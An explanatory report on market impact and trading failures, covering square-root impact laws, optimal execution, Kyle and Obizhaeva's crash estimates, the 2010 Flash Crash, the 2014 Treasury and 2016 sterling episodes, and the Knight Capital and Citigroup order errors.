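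The constant is less certain than the exponent. It averaged 0.84 in Tokyo. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, but had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous trades. With these constants, the order in the worked case would move the price by 0.34% to 0.84%. Part of the movement might also have happened without the purchases, which is the problem of cause and effect from the previous section.

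Researchers disagree about how large that part is. Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, contrast Kyle's view that prices respond to information with an "order-driven" view that prices move because people trade, whatever the reason. They favour the second, pointing out that the impact of a large order fades after the trader stops and doesn't depend on how long the order took, whereas Kyle's model predicts a linear and permanent effect. In their own model, overlapping large orders can produce realistic price swings without any news, provided different traders' orders tend to go in the same direction for long periods. But the model assumes the square-root rule, which has no agreed explanation.

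*The "double" square-root law* (2025) offers a possible explanation of the square-root rule, using Tokyo data to argue that its origin is mechanical. In this account, each small piece of a large order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, and the effect then fades in proportion to one over the square root of the time since the trade. Suppose a trader sends one equal piece a minute. After 100 pieces, the remaining effects add up to about 18.6 times the effect of one piece after a minute. After 400 pieces, the total is about 38.6 times that effect, so four times the volume has about twice the impact, as the rule requires.

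If the order-driven view is broadly right, a fund that buys on a worthless forecast will see the price rise while it buys and slip back afterwards. An owner who scores the forecast when the last order is filled will count the fund's own effect on the price as accuracy. Scoring it again some days later would remove some of the error.

### Trading fast or slowly

Execution algorithms must balance the cost of moving the price against the risk of waiting. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) sets out the standard treatment. It defines temporary impact as a short-lived move away from the equilibrium price, which occurs when trading unbalances supply and demand. Permanent impact is a change in the equilibrium price itself that lasts at least until the whole order is complete. In the paper's main model, temporary impact grows with the speed of trading, while permanent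 impact depends only on the number of shares traded.

Suppose a fund has to sell a million shares, and the price fluctuates with a standard deviation of $1 a day. Selling at a rate of a million shares a day temporarily lowers the price by 50 cents, and selling twice as fast lowers it by twice as much. The whole sale also lowers the price permanently by 20 cents, which costs the fund an average of 10 cents a share because the fall is gradual. Leaving out fees, a sale at a constant rate gives these results:

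| Time taken | Temporary impact, per share | Permanent impact, per share | Uncertainty from price swings, per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a day | $2.00 | $0.10 | $0.29 |
| One day | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.58 |
| Four days | $0.13 | $0.10 | $1.15 |

A fund that cares only about average cost should sell as slowly as its deadline allows, but one that dislikes risk should sell faster, with the largest sales at the start. Almgren and Chriss find the best schedule by minimising the expected cost plus a penalty for its variance. With no deadline, the holding shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each period of length √(η/aσ²), where η measures temporary impact, a is the fund's aversion to risk and σ is volatility. They call this period the trade's "half-life", although it is a little longer than the time needed to sell half.

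This calculation assumes that the fund has no view about where the price is going. A forecaster usually does, and if its signal will be worthless in an hour, it has another reason to trade quickly. Almgren and Chriss found that adjusting the schedule for short-term price trends brings only a small gain. The gain doesn't grow with the size of the order, so for a large order it is a tiny fraction of the cost.

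### Five crashes

For a long time, most economists thought that even very large sales could have little effect on the price of a whole stock market. Studies of individual shares typically suggested that selling 1% of a company's stock lowers its price by at most 1%. After the crash of October 1987, attention turned to portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits a fund's losses by selling shares or index futures as prices fall. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with it, replied that portfolio insurers had sold only 0.2% of the market's value on the worst day, and asked how that could cause a fall of 20%.

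Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that this reasoning uses the wrong units of time. They measure "business time" by the rate at which new bets arrive, where a bet is one independent decision to buy or sell, however many orders it takes to carry out. For a fairly small company in the S&P 500, a bet arrives about every four minutes. For the whole US stock market, including index futures, one arrives about every second. Business time therefore passes about 225 times faster in the whole market, so selling 5% of a day's volume there is like selling 5% of the small company's daily volume every day for 225 days.

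Their formula for the impact of a sale is

fall ≈ 0.05% × (D/$40 million)^(1/3) × (σ/2%)^(4/3) × (Q/1% of V)

where D is the daily volume in dollars, adjusted for inflation. For very large sales they compound the result, so that the fall can't exceed 100%. A sale of 25% of daily volume lowers the small company's price by 1.25%, but the same percentage of the whole market's volume lowers the market by about 9.4%. The older view predicts a fall of 0.1% in both cases.

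They estimated the 0.05% from more than 400,000 orders in US shares from 2001 to 2005, all from occasions when an institution moved its money from one manager to another. This helps with the problem of cause and effect, because such orders don't depend on a forecast of the price. Kyle and Obizhaeva then applied the formula to five crashes for which the size of the sales later became public:

| Event | Sales as % of daily volume | Actual fall | Kyle and Obizhaeva's prediction | Older view's prediction |
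|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1929 | 265% | 25% | 46.43% | 1.36% |
| Crash of October 1987 | 67% | 32% | 16.77% | 0.63% |
| Soros trades, 22 October 1987 | 2.3% | 22% | 6.27% | 0.01% |
| Société Générale, January 2008 | 28% | 9.44% | 10.79% | 0.43% |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | 1.5% | 5.12% | 0.61% | 0.03% |

The closest match is the case of Société Générale, a French bank that sold €50 billion of index futures over three days after discovering a trader's unauthorised positions. The bank said its sales had little effect, pointing out that prices also fell in countries where it sold nothing. Kyle and Obizhaeva reply that European markets are so closely connected that selling in one lowers prices in the others. But investors were already worried about the banking system that month, so the match doesn't prove that the sales caused the whole fall.

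In 1987, portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares over four days. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts that these sales would cause about half of the actual fall in prices. Bad news and breakdowns in trading systems may explain the rest. Falling prices had also prompted the sales. Three months earlier, Leland had told Congress that a one-day fall of about 4% might require $4 billion of sales. By the formula, those sales would have lowered prices by almost another 4%. If so, the feedback was close to the point where it no longer dies out. If each fall caused another 90% as large, and nobody else stepped in to buy, an initial fall of 4% would grow to 40%.

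The formula is a poor fit for both the 1929 crash and the Soros trades. In 1929, brokers sold the shares of customers who had borrowed to invest, and the market fell by only about half the predicted amount. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that bankers slowed the selling by continuing to lend, and that buyers had kept money ready for a crash they expected. The prediction also depends on how many months of earlier data are used to measure normal trading. Using twelve months instead of one lowers the predicted fall to 26.79%, close to the actual fall.

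Three days after the 1987 crash, an investor whom the press identified as George Soros sold 2,400 futures contracts within minutes of the market's opening. The orders had a limit price of 200, below the previous day's close of 258. The predicted price drop from these sales alone is 6.27%. Including a broker's mistaken sales and a pension fund's orders from later that morning raises it to 13.85%, still well short of the actual 22%.

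A more general weakness is that the results depend on impact being proportional to size. When Kyle and Obizhaeva used a square-root formula, the predicted falls were only 3.9% for 1929, 1.3% for the 1987 crash and 0.2% for 2010. They report that the square root fits orders in individual shares somewhat better, while a straight line fits slightly better for the largest 1% of orders in the most active shares. Using a straight line is therefore defensible, but they fitted it to orders that averaged about 4% of daily volume and applied it to sales many times larger. They also chose events in which prices had crashed, so the table doesn't show how often similar sales happened without a crash.

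### What 2010 suggests about speed

Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that sales as large as the one in May 2010 happen several times a year, usually without a crash. The 2010 sale was unusually fast. An execution algorithm sold $4.37 billion of index futures in about 20 minutes, whereas two orders of similar size in earlier months had taken five or six hours. If temporary impact is proportional to speed, selling 15 times faster raises the predicted price fall from 0.61% to about 9%, more than the actual fall of 5.12%.

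The other four cases are broadly consistent with this explanation. The Soros trades were also very fast, and prices fell much further than predicted, then recovered within minutes, as in 2010. In 1929, when the selling was spread over weeks, prices fell less than predicted. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that traders take very rapid selling as a sign that terrible news is coming, and prices rebound when no news arrives. Kyle and Obizhaeva call their discussion speculative, and five events are too few to separate the effect of speed from other causes, such as the withdrawal of other traders in 2010.

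The 2010 sale shows that limiting the size of a trade is not enough. Many large investors try to keep their trades below 5% or 10% of average daily volume. The 2010 order was about 3.3% of daily volume in the futures, or 1.5% if the underlying shares are included, so a 5% limit would have allowed it. A forecaster that trades on its forecasts needs a limit on how much it can trade per minute as well as per day.

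### Prices that drift towards models

Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, study what happens when the models that traders use affect prices directly. They assume that the price s drifts towards r, the valuation that the market's dominant strategy implies:

change in s = ε(r − s) × time elapsed + random noise

The number ε is the strength of the pull. If ε is zero, the price moves at random. If r stays fixed, the expected gap between r and s halves every 0.69/ε units of time.

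They apply this equation to market makers. A market maker's valuation is the midpoint between its buying and selling prices, and it depends on both its beliefs and how many shares it holds. A market maker that holds more shares than it wants lowers both prices to attract buyers. When most market makers use the same rule and hold too many shares, the price drifts down. Kleitsikas and colleagues derive the best response for a market maker that knows about this drift. For example, it can sell before its competitors' rule pushes the price down.

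If other market makers copy that response, the drift changes and the response is no longer the best. Repeated adjustment doesn't generally converge, but there is provably a stable strategy that remains the best response to the drift it creates. For market makers indifferent to risk, the stable valuation is the current price. If they all expected a rise, their prices would create a drift that better-informed traders could exploit.

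For market makers that dislike risk, the stable strategy lowers the valuation of excess stock by (e^(ετ) − 1)/ετ times as much as the standard formula does, where τ is the time left in the trading period. When ετ is 1, the reduction is about 72% larger. This result depends on the assumption that a market maker expects its stock to stay at its current level, and on a simplified model of how the arrival of orders depends on the prices it offers.

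The main assumption is the pull. In Kyle's model, a valuation affects the price through orders, so a trader with little money has little influence. In the model by Kleitsikas and colleagues, ε stands for that whole process, and the equation doesn't specify how much trading is needed to produce a given pull. The evidence comes entirely from simulations, with 1,000 runs for each setting. When ε was above about 4, the market maker that allowed for the drift earned more than one using the standard formula. But the simulated prices came from the same equation, so the result shows how valuable it would be to know about such a drift, not whether real prices have one. Kleitsikas and colleagues also leave open whether several market makers, each allowing for the others' effects, would arrive at the stable strategy.

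## How automated selling and shrinking liquidity fed each other

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss within another fifteen. No news explained either movement. An execution algorithm was selling a very large number of index futures at the time, but by Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, a sale of that size would lower prices by only 0.61%. Much of the rest of the fall probably came from how other traders and their programs responded.

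The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US shares, investigated. Their staff released the main findings on 30 September 2010, as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The seller was Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company. It set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it already owned.

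### From 2:32 to 3:08

The regulators' staff reconstructed the afternoon as follows, in New York time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's algorithm starts selling in a market that is already volatile and short of buyers |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs buy the contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they bought earlier, and prices fall faster |
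| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and futures prices steady and then rise |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
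| 3:08 | Futures are almost back to their level before the drop |

The arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares by buying cheap E-minis and selling the underlying shares or funds that track the index. Falling share prices then triggered stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. With few buyers left, some of these orders traded at absurd prices. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that Accenture shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

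### Selling at 9% of volume

Waddell & Reed's algorithm aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. Volume is usually a reasonable guide to how much a trader can sell, because busy markets tend to have many buyers. But that afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders quickly passing the same contracts to one another. The algorithm counted those trades like any others and sold faster.

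On the three previous days, the market traded about 5,900 E-minis a minute. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to finish, but it finished in about 20 minutes.

A simple calculation shows how the loop can speed up a sale. Suppose the market would trade 6,000 contracts a minute without the algorithm, and each contract it sells changes hands m times within a minute, counting the original sale. The algorithm's sales then add m × 9% of the previous minute's volume to the next minute's. Volume settles at 6,000/(1 − 0.09m), with these results:

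| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,593 | 593 | 126 minutes |
| 5 | 10,909 | 982 | 76 minutes |
| 10 | 60,000 | 5,400 | 14 minutes |

The rule is almost harmless if the first buyer keeps the contract. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, volume never settles, and sales accelerate until the algorithm runs out of contracts to sell. Nobody has measured m, the number of times each contract changed hands, for that afternoon, and other people's selling also raised volume. The table therefore illustrates the loop but doesn't show how much of the speed the loop caused.

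Within the previous year, Waddell & Reed had made a similar sale over more than five hours. Its traders entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms based on price and time as well as volume. The market may also have been calmer that day, but the earlier method would have let the firm slow its selling as prices fell.

The speed of the selling can't be the whole explanation, though. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, averaging about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven minutes, about twice as fast, while the price was rising. The market could absorb the faster selling once enough buyers had returned.

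### Five seconds without trading

Many people credit the buyers' return to the pause. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, automatically pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price too far, which for E-minis meant more than six index points. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. This gave buyers time to place orders before anyone could sell to them. The exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price.

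Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, which is good evidence that the pause worked, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. Around the time the crash began, reports of some trades in the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 started to arrive late. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, at which point the reporting system began to label those trades as delayed. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't tell which prices were current, and returned once the labels made this clear. But the frantic trading may equally have caused the late reports, and the pause may have helped to correct them. Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

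### What the fastest traders did

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), a different paper with the same main title, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May to find out who bought and sold. Their data identified the buying and selling accounts in each trade. More than 15,000 accounts traded on the day of the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues defined an intermediary as an account that traded often but kept its holdings small. It had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days. On average over those days, its closing position could not exceed 5% of its daily volume, and its typical deviation from that position during the day could not exceed 0.5% of volume. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the others, nearly 200 accounts, Market Makers. They based these labels on trading before the crash, so an account that behaved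 differently on 6 May kept its label.

They classified the remaining accounts separately each day. Fundamental Buyers and Fundamental Sellers ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of their volume, as long-term institutional investors typically do. Small Traders traded fewer than 10 contracts. The rest were Opportunistic Traders, a mixed group that included arbitrageurs.

The intermediaries' capacity was far smaller than the sale. Their combined net holdings didn't exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. High Frequency Traders held at most about 4,000, and Market Makers at most 1,500. In the minutes before the pause, Fundamental Sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference, probably because many of them could simultaneously sell shares, so they didn't have to bet on a recovery.

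Kirilenko and colleagues measured how the intermediaries' holdings changed, second by second, as the price moved. Over the four days, excluding the crash, High Frequency Traders as a group bought about 31 contracts in any second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, and sold as many when it fell by one. The researchers found no significant change in this relationship during the 13 minutes when prices were collapsing, but their estimate for that period is too imprecise to rule out a change of a dozen contracts in either direction. Price movements also explain only about 2% of the variation in the group's trading, so its trading could have changed in other ways even if this relationship stayed the same.

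The Market Makers traded differently during the crash. Normally, when the price fell by a tick, they bought about 15 contracts in a second, which slowed the fall. Now they bought only one or two, and a second later they sold about 11.

### How ordinary behaviour made things worse

Traders who behave as usual can still do harm if the effect of their behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose each of 16 high-frequency traders is willing to hold up to 250 contracts, and sells when it reaches that limit. On a normal day, a pension fund or some other investor soon buys the contracts. But if investors as a whole are selling, the most likely buyer is another high-frequency trader, which soon reaches its own limit and sells too. Each firm keeps its risk as low as usual, but the firms can't reduce their combined holdings by trading with each other. Their trading only raises the volume,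 and higher volume made Waddell & Reed's algorithm sell faster.

High-frequency traders also tend to take the last orders at a price just before it changes. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of the selling that traded immediately against waiting buy orders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the best buying price fell. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this as fast traders reacting to new information before slower ones can cancel their orders. When about 500 contracts are waiting at each price, as was usual that week, this costs slower traders a little money and the price moves by one tick. But if only 1,050 contracts are waiting at all prices combined, taking the last orders at one price exposes the next, which may have hardly any orders either.

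A firm reviewing its own program after the crash could have found that the program had worked exactly as designed. The firm would have learned more by testing how the program behaves when most of its usual buyers are absent and many similar programs are selling.

Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, studied 148 flash crashes in the shares of 37 large French companies in 2013. They found that high-frequency traders, mainly investment banks and their clients, started most of the crashes, and that market makers made them worse, especially when several shares fell together. Slower traders were the buyers. The exchange paid some high-frequency firms to supply liquidity, but they didn't supply enough to prevent the crashes.

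The difference may come from who counts as a high-frequency trader. The French data include investment banks, which made 61% of the trades, whereas Kirilenko and colleagues studied 16 accounts that consistently kept their holdings small. The French crashes were also much smaller, and none triggered a trading halt. In one typical crash, a company's shares fell by 2.35% in 15 minutes. Bellia and colleagues cite another study that defined extreme price movements differently and found that high-frequency traders supplied liquidity on average.

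### Disputes over the cause

Waddell & Reed rejected the blame, saying it was one of more than 250 firms trading E-minis at the time. Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected to the official account, saying the algorithm only placed sell orders and waited for buyers to come to it. If so, it couldn't have used up the buy orders directly. Kirilenko and colleagues reply that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained the seller's own trading records, found that half of its orders were market orders. That answers the strongest version of Nanex's objection, but the other half were less aggressive than the official account might suggest.

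Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) offers evidence for another cause, the breakdown of arbitrage between markets. When arbitrageurs stop buying from a large seller to resell elsewhere, the seller can sell only to buyers in its own market. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld reports that seconds before the crash, prices for the same thing began to differ unusually widely between markets, both for E-minis and the main S&P 500 fund and for the 31 shares that crashed most severely. The shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash, according to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge.

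Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. A general withdrawal by market makers could have caused both the price differences and the crash, and the differences would then be an early symptom. But their explanation fits the finding that Opportunistic Traders bought most of what the long-term investors sold. The High Frequency Traders could hold only about 4,000 contracts, so the futures market depended heavily on arbitrageurs to take the rest.

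In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. Sarao had placed large sell orders a little above the current price. The authorities alleged that this gave other traders a false impression of heavy selling and contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea didn't settle whether the orders had caused the crash.

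Aldrich and colleagues tested the spoofing allegation by reconstructing the E-mini order book to the millisecond, at the ten best prices on each side. In the hour before the crash, sell orders came to heavily outnumber buy orders, but only at prices some way from the current one, a pattern consistent with the spoofing charges. Across a range of days, however, the researchers found little or no relationship between such distant imbalances and later prices, and any statistically detectable effect was minuscule. Experts working for the government had reached the opposite conclusion.

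Aldrich and colleagues also compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when the CME handled a record number of messages. Investors were nervous on both days and prices followed similar paths for much of the afternoon, but prices didn't suddenly collapse on the 2011 date, so heavy electronic traffic alone is not enough to cause a crash. They conclude that a nervous market and the way Waddell & Reed sold are sufficient to explain the crash. They can't rule out that some firms' programs watched for distant imbalances and withdrew because of Sarao's orders, since those firms keep their programs secret.

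### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

Four years later, US government bond prices also moved sharply and quickly reversed, this time without any obvious large trade. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond fell from 2.02% to 1.86%, meaning its price jumped. By 9:45 the yield was back at 1.99%. Staff from five US agencies published their findings in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

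The morning's only notable news was a slightly disappointing retail sales report at 8:30. Such a surprise would normally lower the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 percentage points in 25 minutes. Many investors had bet on rising interest rates and were buying bonds or futures to close those bets. Over the next hour, market depth shrank. By the time of the sudden movement, it was about a fifth of its usual level for that time of day, while trading volume was six to ten times its average.

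The staff looked for a single large order or a mistake and found neither. Two buyers did place market orders early in the price jump, for 3,000 and 2,100 futures contracts, worth roughly $300 million and $210 million. But orders of that size were common on other days and rarely moved prices much.

The firms that normally supply liquidity had limited their losses in two ways. Banks that deal in bonds widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and at times offered no bonds for sale. Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer, kept the gap narrow but offered smaller amounts. Together, these responses left buyers with far less to buy.

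The principal trading firms also did much of the buying. As a group, they bought aggressively while the price rose and sold aggressively while it fell, but they took the opposite side of other traders' orders in similar amounts, so their net position hardly changed. When the staff examined individual algorithms, they found that most of the aggressive purchases increased the buyer's existing exposure, whereas a market maker's hedging would have reduced it. Some programs were supplying liquidity while others, possibly at the same firm, used it up by trading in the direction of the price.

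Futures traders could see only the ten nearest prices on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the rising price brought several large sell orders into view. The price then began to fall, possibly because traders could now see these orders, most of which never traded.

The 2014 movement therefore appears not to have needed one large buyer, although the staff's data don't rule one out. The data covered the main electronic markets for bonds and futures, but not trades between dealers and their customers, or trades in interest rate options and swaps. A large trade missing from the data could have prompted many ordinary-sized ones in the markets the staff studied.

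### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar, most of it within 40 seconds, and recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) uses records from a platform that handles 5–10% of spot trading between the two currencies. A minute before the fall, the ten best prices on each side held orders worth £60 million. By 12:07:17 a.m., almost no buy orders remained.

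The three researchers, who worked at the Bank of England, estimated how far the observed selling should have moved the price. Their method, which allows for traders splitting large orders into small ones, gives a fall of between 1.03% and 2.87%. The pound fell by 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, so one large sell order could explain the start of the episode but not the rest. The records don't show that a single seller was responsible; several people selling at once could have produced the same imbalance.

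*The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by a group of central bankers for the Bank for International Settlements, attributes the pound's fall to a combination of causes, particularly the time of day and selling that followed automatically from the fall. Some traders had to sell pounds to hedge options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at an agreed price. The fall also triggered stop-loss orders. At that hour, the staff on duty at some banks were less willing or less able to take risks.

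Most currency trading takes place privately between dealers and clients, so there is no single order book to reconstruct. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) instead used confidential reports of currency derivatives trades, mostly agreements to exchange pounds for dollars at a later date. During the crash, dealers' trading volume fell to less than 1% of its usual level, and the cost of buying and then selling rose about sixtyfold. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms stepped in to buy, but at lower prices.

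Dealers normally pass on the risk of client trades by trading with one another. Trades between dealers fell from 61% of all transactions to 2%, and dealers could hedge only 31% of their client trades. A dealer that can't pass on a purchase has to hold it while the price falls, so it trades less or stops, which makes hedging harder for other dealers. Schroeder and colleagues also found that illiquidity spread in both directions between derivatives and immediate currency trading, because dealers in each market use prices in the other as a guide. They found no evidence that dealers withdrew because their clients were better informed.

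The same dependence between markets may have made a trading pause harmful. An automatic safeguard halted sterling futures during the fall, much as the CME's pause had halted E-minis in 2010. But trading in the currency itself continued, and some market makers are thought to rely on futures prices when setting their own. Noss and colleagues suggest the halt may have led these firms to withdraw, though they can't say how much it mattered. The investigators couldn't rule out a mistyped order as one of the causes, but The Independent reported that they found no hard evidence of one.

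## Order systems that kept trading after an error

Investigators couldn't establish whether a mistyped order contributed to the fall in sterling. In two other incidents, regulators traced the trading to specific mistakes. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after an incomplete software update. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of European shares in 2022 after a trader typed a number into the wrong box. In both cases the error arose after somebody had decided what to trade but before the orders reached the market. An acting forecaster's orders pass through similar systems, so its owner could suffer such losses even if its forecasts were perfect.

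### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, accounted for about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's systems and, to fill them, sent "child" orders to exchanges.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had previously switched on a function called Power Peg when set to "yes". Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, and intended to delete it when installing the new code.

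Power Peg originally relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and didn't retest Power Peg. The move disabled this safeguard, but nobody found out because nobody was using Power Peg.

In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation. On 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

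The runaway trading would not have happened without all four of the old code, the disabled counter, the reused flag and the missed server. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It held these positions even though nobody at Knight had formed a view about any of the companies. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%.

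### Knight's missed warnings

Knight's staff could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, pre-market orders triggered 97 e-mails to staff from an internal system, which named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that included trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on this account but hadn't connected it to any control that could block orders. The monitoring program didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would probably have ended the trading almost at once.

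Knight had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. One of Knight's trading groups also had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much money, but SMARS had nothing similar.

Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working and returned to the previous version, a common remedy for a bad update. That version contained the fault, so new orders now switched on Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

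Ten months earlier, a Knight trading desk had mistakenly used test data to generate prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 incident, it paid a $12 million penalty for breaking a rule on brokers' access to markets, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

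Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup's London company: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give largely matching accounts of the morning.

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader tried to offset part of Citigroup's resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

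One field on the screen should have revealed the mistake by showing the basket's value. But a price feed had failed, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

Citigroup's controls then removed most of the basket:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
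|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected some of the rest | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the basket, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, including some from orders that its controls later suspended. That was 0.3% of the basket but 24 times the intended sale.

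### Limits and warnings

A hard limit blocks any order that exceeds it, and the trader can't override it. Citigroup's order-entry system had hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock, but none for the basket as a whole. The average order was for about $1.3 billion, so most passed. A basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, could have reached almost $700 billion without exceeding the dollar limit.

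Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to the value of a whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same control in London would have stopped all the orders, as would a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume. London applied the volume limit to orders sent straight to exchanges, but not to those sent through the trading algorithms.

The other limits were soft, meaning the trader could dismiss them. They applied to baskets above $100 million, single orders above $50 million and orders above 30% of a stock's average daily volume. The system listed 711 hard and soft warnings in one box, with only the first 18 visible. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. At the bottom of the list was a warning that the system couldn't calculate the basket's total value because it lacked market data. A final box showed a total of about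 $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The trader made an obvious mistake, but Citigroup had given its staff reasons to take such warnings lightly. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that a similar warning box often appeared because of problems with data and price limits. In August 2020, internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons to override soft limits. According to the PRA, traders in another part of the business changed the size limit on their own price-quoting system about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval.

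### How the algorithm sold the shares

The remaining orders went to an execution algorithm that sold more at times of day when each stock usually trades heavily, aiming for the volume-weighted average price. Because its schedule came from past volumes, its own sales didn't make it sell faster, unlike those of the algorithm in the 2010 Flash Crash. The FCA found that it worked as Citigroup expected. But spreading a sale over the day doesn't help much if the order is thousands of times too large, and trading is often thin on public holidays, as that Monday was in the UK.

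Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, which reproduces the Finnish exchange's disciplinary decision, reports falls of about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden. Prices recovered after about seven minutes. The UK regulators wrote only that the falls coincided with Citigroup's sales, but the Nordic exchanges concluded that Citigroup was the largest seller and had triggered them.

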